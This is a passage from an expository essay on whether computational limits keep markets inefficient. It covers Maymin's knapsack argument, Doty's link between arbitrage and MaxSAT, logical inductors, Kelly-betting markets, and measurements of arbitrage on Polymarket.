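His argument assumes that prices reflect all the information in past prices only if investors can find any strategy that would have made a significant profit. A given strategy is easy to check by running it on the past data, so the question is how hard it is to find a profitable one.

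With one stock, finding the best strategy is easy. A strategy based on the last three moves specifies whether to hold the stock after each of eight possible patterns, so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, strategies. (Maymin's formula gives 16, which is wrong.) Instead of trying them all, we can add up the returns that followed each pattern and hold the stock after the patterns with a positive total.

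Maymin therefore adds a second premise, that investors choose among many stocks with a limited budget. Each possible purchase has a price and a later return, and the investor wants a set of purchases that fits the budget and returns more than some amount K. Finding such a set is the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Maymin handles the joint hypothesis problem by letting the model of risk determine K. His last premise is that investors look at longer patterns as the price record grows, so the knapsack problem keeps growing too. He concludes that if P and NP differ, the search will eventually become too large for any investor to complete, and some profitable strategies will remain.

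One weakness of this argument is that knapsack problems are among the easiest NP-complete problems in practice. Standard methods can find, in polynomial time, a set of purchases that earns at least 99% of the maximum profit. Maymin accepts that approximations can be fast, but replies that the few profitable strategies they miss would be enormously valuable. That can't be true here, because the missed strategies could add at most 1% of the available profit.

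Even if the search were hard, the market could still be efficient for every investor, because no investor can profit from a strategy that none of them can find. Maymin's conclusion depends on comparing prices with all possible strategies. No efficiently computable trader can exploit LIA's prices, and the proof doesn't assume that P equals NP. However, LIA's market maker uses far more time than those traders, and it only has to eliminate their profits in the long run, whereas Maymin expects an efficient market to price in every pattern promptly.

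Maymin also tries to show directly that an efficient market could solve hard problems. He treats each variable in a logical formula as a stock. The condition "A or B or not C" becomes an order to buy A, buy B or sell C, and as soon as one part goes through, the rest is cancelled. An investor places such an order for every condition in the formula, and Maymin claims that an efficient market would fill them all if the formula had a solution. He acknowledges that exchanges don't offer orders like this across different stocks. His reasoning also has a gap, because other traders could sell B to the investor under one order and buy it back under another. All the orders could then go through even though B would have to be both true and false.

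Maymin predicts that undiscovered strategies become more profitable as data accumulate. His evidence comes from momentum investing, which means buying stocks that have recently done well and selling those that have done badly. Published returns for this strategy were −6.56% for 1927–1940, 3.65% for 1941–1965 and 5.10% for 1965–1989, while the main database of stock prices grew from 125,000 entries to 1.75 million. The returns rose as he predicted, but three periods and one strategy are too little evidence to separate the effect of more data from everything else that changed, including computing power, which he mentions.

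Weinberger objects that Maymin considers only when to enter a trade, although the profit also depends on getting out. He also objects that Maymin ignores the order book, the list of offers waiting on an exchange. Weinberger argues that deciding whether a given order will ever go through is PSPACE-complete, which would make it at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. His proof uses waiting orders as a computer's memory and brokers' conditional orders as its program. It shows that someone could build an order book that is very hard to predict, but not that ordinary order books are hard to predict.

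### Sure profits that are hard to recognise

Finding an arbitrage can be hard even when all the prices are visible. Doty (2026), in *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities*, studies markets where people can bet on any logical combination of statements. In his example, A is "the Nasdaq will rise 1% by Friday" and B is "the S&P 500 will rise 1% by Friday". A share pays $1 if its statement is true. A share of A costs 40 cents and a share of B costs 50 cents, while someone else will pay 30 cents for a share of "A and B" and 70 cents for a share of "A or B". A trader who buys A and B and sells the other two spends 90 cents and receives $1. If both statements are true, the trader then receives $2 and owes $2. If only one is true, the trader receives $1 and owes $1, and if neither is, the trader receives and owes nothing. The payouts cancel in every case, so the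 trader keeps the 10-cent difference.

Doty's theorem gives a general test for such trades. Buying A for 40 cents has the same effect as selling "not A" for 60, so we can turn every purchase into a sale. The trader has then sold "A and B", "A or B", "not A" and "not B" for a total of $2.10. It owes $1 for each of these statements that is true, so its worst case is the largest number of them that can be true together, which is two. In general, a set of trades guarantees a profit of at least k dollars exactly when

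largest number of sold statements that can be true together ≤ total received − k.

Finding this number is a standard hard problem called MaxSAT. Doty proves the equivalence in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. He also shows that each arbitrage corresponds to a law of probability that the prices break. In the example, the prices break the law that P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

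To show that a set of trades is an arbitrage, we have to show that it doesn't lose money in any possible case, and 40 independent statements give about a trillion cases. As with the Dutch book built from 3SAT clauses, nobody knows a method that is always much faster than checking every case. Simpler bets don't necessarily help. Maymin reports a 2007 result by Chen and colleagues that finding arbitrage is NP-hard even when every bet has the form "horse A will beat horse B".

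Sure profits can therefore remain in a market because nobody has recognised them. Most arbitrages need not be hidden, since practical programs solve many large MaxSAT problems. A trader doesn't have to prove that a trade is safe before making it. Suppose that each day a program can quickly write down a set of trades that guarantees a profit of 10 cents, although verifying the guarantee would take years. Every plausible world obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", so the trader's plausible net worth rises by at least 10 cents a day from the start. A logical inductor can't keep offering such trades forever. It can keep offering only arbitrages that no efficiently computable trader can pick out, even by a method the trader can't justify.

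### Prices without a market maker

LIA's market maker receives each order as a formula before setting the price, and must then trade any quantity at that price. Nobody has this role on a stock exchange. Traders post the prices at which they will buy or sell limited quantities, and a trade happens only when someone accepts. Some offers are hidden. According to figures Weinberger cites, orders that conceal their full size made up more than 25% of one day's trading in a major stock-index future in 2019.

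A market can learn without a market maker, as in Beygelzimer and colleagues' model, where Kelly bettors trade only with one another. In the earlier example, forecaster A gave rain an 80% chance when the price was 50 cents, and a rainy day raised A's share of the dollar from 25 cents to 40. A statistician who had given A's forecast a 25% probability of being right would also raise it to 40% by Bayes' theorem, since 0.25 × 0.8 / 0.5 is 0.4. The price therefore changes exactly as a Bayesian's forecast would, even though no bettor revises its own forecast, because money moves to the bettors who predicted well and gives them more influence over the price.

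Many real bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. A full Kelly bettor who thinks an event is 80% likely when the price is 50 cents would stake 60% of their wealth. Someone with the same belief who stakes half of that behaves like a full Kelly bettor with a belief of 65%, midway between 80% and the price. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that if everyone bets this way, the price depends more on recent events than on older ones.

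The price can only be about as good as the best bettor with a reasonable share of the wealth. If all the bettors are wrong in the same way, the price is wrong too. A newcomer who brings $1 to a market worth $1 million and sees the error could in principle turn that dollar into almost $1 million before the established bettors ran out of money. The model also assumes that every bet settles before the next one and that bettors don't try to influence the price.

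### Who pays for the information

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices can't reflect all available information if it costs money to gather. If they did, traders who had paid for information would earn no more than those who just looked at the prices, so nobody would pay, and the prices would stop reflecting the information. Weinberger applies the argument to computation, and expects a market to remain inefficient enough that the return on further computing just covers its cost. Maymin replies that students and hobbyists search for profitable strategies at little or no cost to themselves, but that reply only covers strategies they have the means to look for.

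LIA avoids the paradox only because none of its traders pays for computation. In LIA's market, the third trader on the list can never make $96 on a budget of $2, so if running its program cost 1 cent a day, it would certainly have lost money after 9,600 days. A trader who cared about profit would eventually stop, and nothing would then prevent the mistakes it had been correcting. LIA keeps running the program anyway. The construction thus proves that inexploitable prices are possible if someone else pays for the computing, but not that traders looking for profit would produce them.

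A related puzzle is why people trade on information at all, since someone who offers to sell you a stock for $50 may know it is worth less. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that private information alone won't lead rational traders to trade if they start from the same prior beliefs and have no other reason to trade. Each would treat the other's willingness to trade as evidence against the deal.

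This no-trade theorem doesn't apply to LIA, because its traders are fixed programs that share no beliefs and infer nothing from each other's offers. LIA doesn't need anyone to trade with the market maker. Where possible, the market maker chooses prices at which TradingFirm's total order is zero, so the trades the firm would make at other prices keep the prices in place. The theorem doesn't apply to Beygelzimer and colleagues' bettors either, because they keep different beliefs. If they all adopted the market price as their belief, they would stop betting and the price would stop adjusting to outcomes.

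### Players with unequal computing power

In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) ask whether limited computation could lead players with the same beliefs to trade. In their model, each of two players chooses in advance a sequence of moves that repeats forever, and the length of the repeating part measures the player's computing power. They look for pairs of sequences where neither player could gain much by switching to another sequence with a repeating part of the same length. They call reaching such an equilibrium "no trade" and failing to reach one "trade".

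Li and Deng consider lengths that grow without limit while the relative difference between them shrinks to zero. They prove that the players can reach an equilibrium in every game if and only if, from some point on, their lengths always differ, so players with equal computing power may fail to reach one.

Matching pennies shows why. Suppose each win is worth $1. If both players repeat sequences of the same length, the sequences line up the same way in every cycle. One player wins at most half the rounds and could switch to a sequence that wins every round, gaining at least 50 cents a round. If instead the player who wants the coins to match repeats "heads, tails" and the other repeats "heads, tails, tails", each move of one player meets each move of the other exactly once over six rounds, so neither can gain from timing. Both players average 50 cents a round. The player who wants a match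 could earn about 67 cents by always showing tails, a gain of 17 cents. Longer sequences can make the possible gain as small as we like.

This changes if players can choose sequences shorter than their computing power allows. A player can then copy the length of the opponent's sequence and time its moves again. Li and Deng prove that in matching pennies one player can then always gain at least a third of a dollar by switching, whatever the players' computing power.

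These results about repeated sequences are sound, but the model has no prices, goods or private information. A player wanting to change its sequence doesn't mean that a buyer has found a seller, so the theorem doesn't show that equally powerful traders would trade in a real market. It also covers only players with almost equal computing power, so it provides little evidence about large differences.

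### What costs leave standing

The definition of exploitation lets a trader buy any number of shares at the posted price without paying a fee. If each trade costs 1 cent a share, a proved theorem can stay at 99 cents forever, because nobody gains by correcting it. Large orders also move prices. In Weinberger's example, a price usually alternates between $5 and $6. The first trader to notice buys at $5 and sells at $6, but this uses up the best offers, so the next trader buys at $5.10, sells at $5.90 and makes 80 cents instead of $1.

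The definition lets a trader wait any length of time for "1+1=2" to appear on the list, even if it is down $5 million in the meantime, but a real trader might go bankrupt first. Even a sure profit may not be worth waiting for. If a set of shares costs 98 cents and is certain to pay $1 in a year, the return is about 2%, so anyone who can earn 4% on a bank deposit won't buy it.

Researchers can measure some of these effects on Polymarket, an online prediction market. It sells YES and NO shares that pay $1 or nothing, and a public blockchain records every trade. When a question has several possible answers and exactly one will be right, the prices of a YES share in each answer should add up to $1.

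Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, examined Polymarket questions that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. They calculated average prices from completed trades, carrying a price forward for up to two and a half hours if nobody traded. In 7,051 of 17,218 cases (41%), the sum of the YES and NO prices for a single outcome at some point differed from $1 by enough to count as an arbitrage opportunity. They estimated that traders made about $40 million from arbitrage.

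A later measurement is far lower. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, point out that Polymarket's YES and NO prices for one outcome come from the same order book, because an offer to buy YES at 60 cents is also an offer to sell NO at 40. They compared the two sides over a week in May 2026, using 308 million messages from the exchange, and found only 20 mismatches, all apparently errors in the data feed. This suggests that many of the gaps Saguillo and colleagues found within single outcomes came from combining prices from different moments. Gebele and colleagues therefore leave them out, and set stricter conditions for the rest:

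| | Saguillo and colleagues | Gebele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from YES and NO on one outcome | $10.6 million | not counted |
| Profit across several outcomes | $29 million | $291,424 |
| Time allowed to complete a set of trades | about half an hour | 10 seconds or 10 minutes, depending on the method |
| Unlikely outcomes may be missing from the set | yes | no |

Both columns cover questions that closed in the same year. A trader who leaves out an unlikely outcome takes a risk, so the higher estimate includes profits that weren't certain. The lower estimate misses traders who assembled their sets slowly, but it is probably the better guide to risk-free profit.

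Gebele and colleagues' most useful evidence concerns how long traders have to wait for their money. Suppose A, B and C are the only candidates in an election. A NO share on A and a NO share on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as $1 in cash plus a YES share on C. Polymarket lets traders convert the two NO shares into the cash and the YES share immediately, but not the reverse. If NO shares are too cheap, a trader can buy them, convert them and get cash back within seconds. If YES shares are too cheap, the trader has to buy a complete set of them and usually wait for the result.

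In hours sampled during April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes where YES shares were too cheap after fees and only 36 where NO shares were. Many of the episodes they timed lasted nearly the whole hour. Among those that began and ended within the hour, the median length was about 16 seconds for YES shares and 8 seconds for NO shares, though the NO figure is based on only five episodes. In an older version of Polymarket without conversion, the two kinds of mispricing were about equally common. That version differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that conversion caused the change. It does fit the idea that Polymarket is more efficient where traders get their money back quickly.

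Traders made about $1.09 million in total from trades that used conversion, compared with $32,000 from sets they held until the result. The total excludes a suspicious group of trades that made $381,748 in seven minutes. The median profit on a conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about 8 cents in early 2026, as we would expect if more traders were competing for the same opportunities.

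Doty's result matters most for arbitrage that depends on logical links between separate questions. "Who will win the state?" and "By how much?" are linked, for example, but Polymarket lists them separately. Saguillo and colleagues' estimate of $40 million includes profits from such links, but nearly all of it comes from the two kinds of trade in the table. They used a language model to look for links among 46,360 pairs of questions about the 2024 US elections, after reducing each question to at most five answers. The model marked 1,576 pairs as linked. An automatic check reduced these to 374, and the researchers read those and found only 13 with the kind of link they were looking for. They left links among three or more questions for later work.
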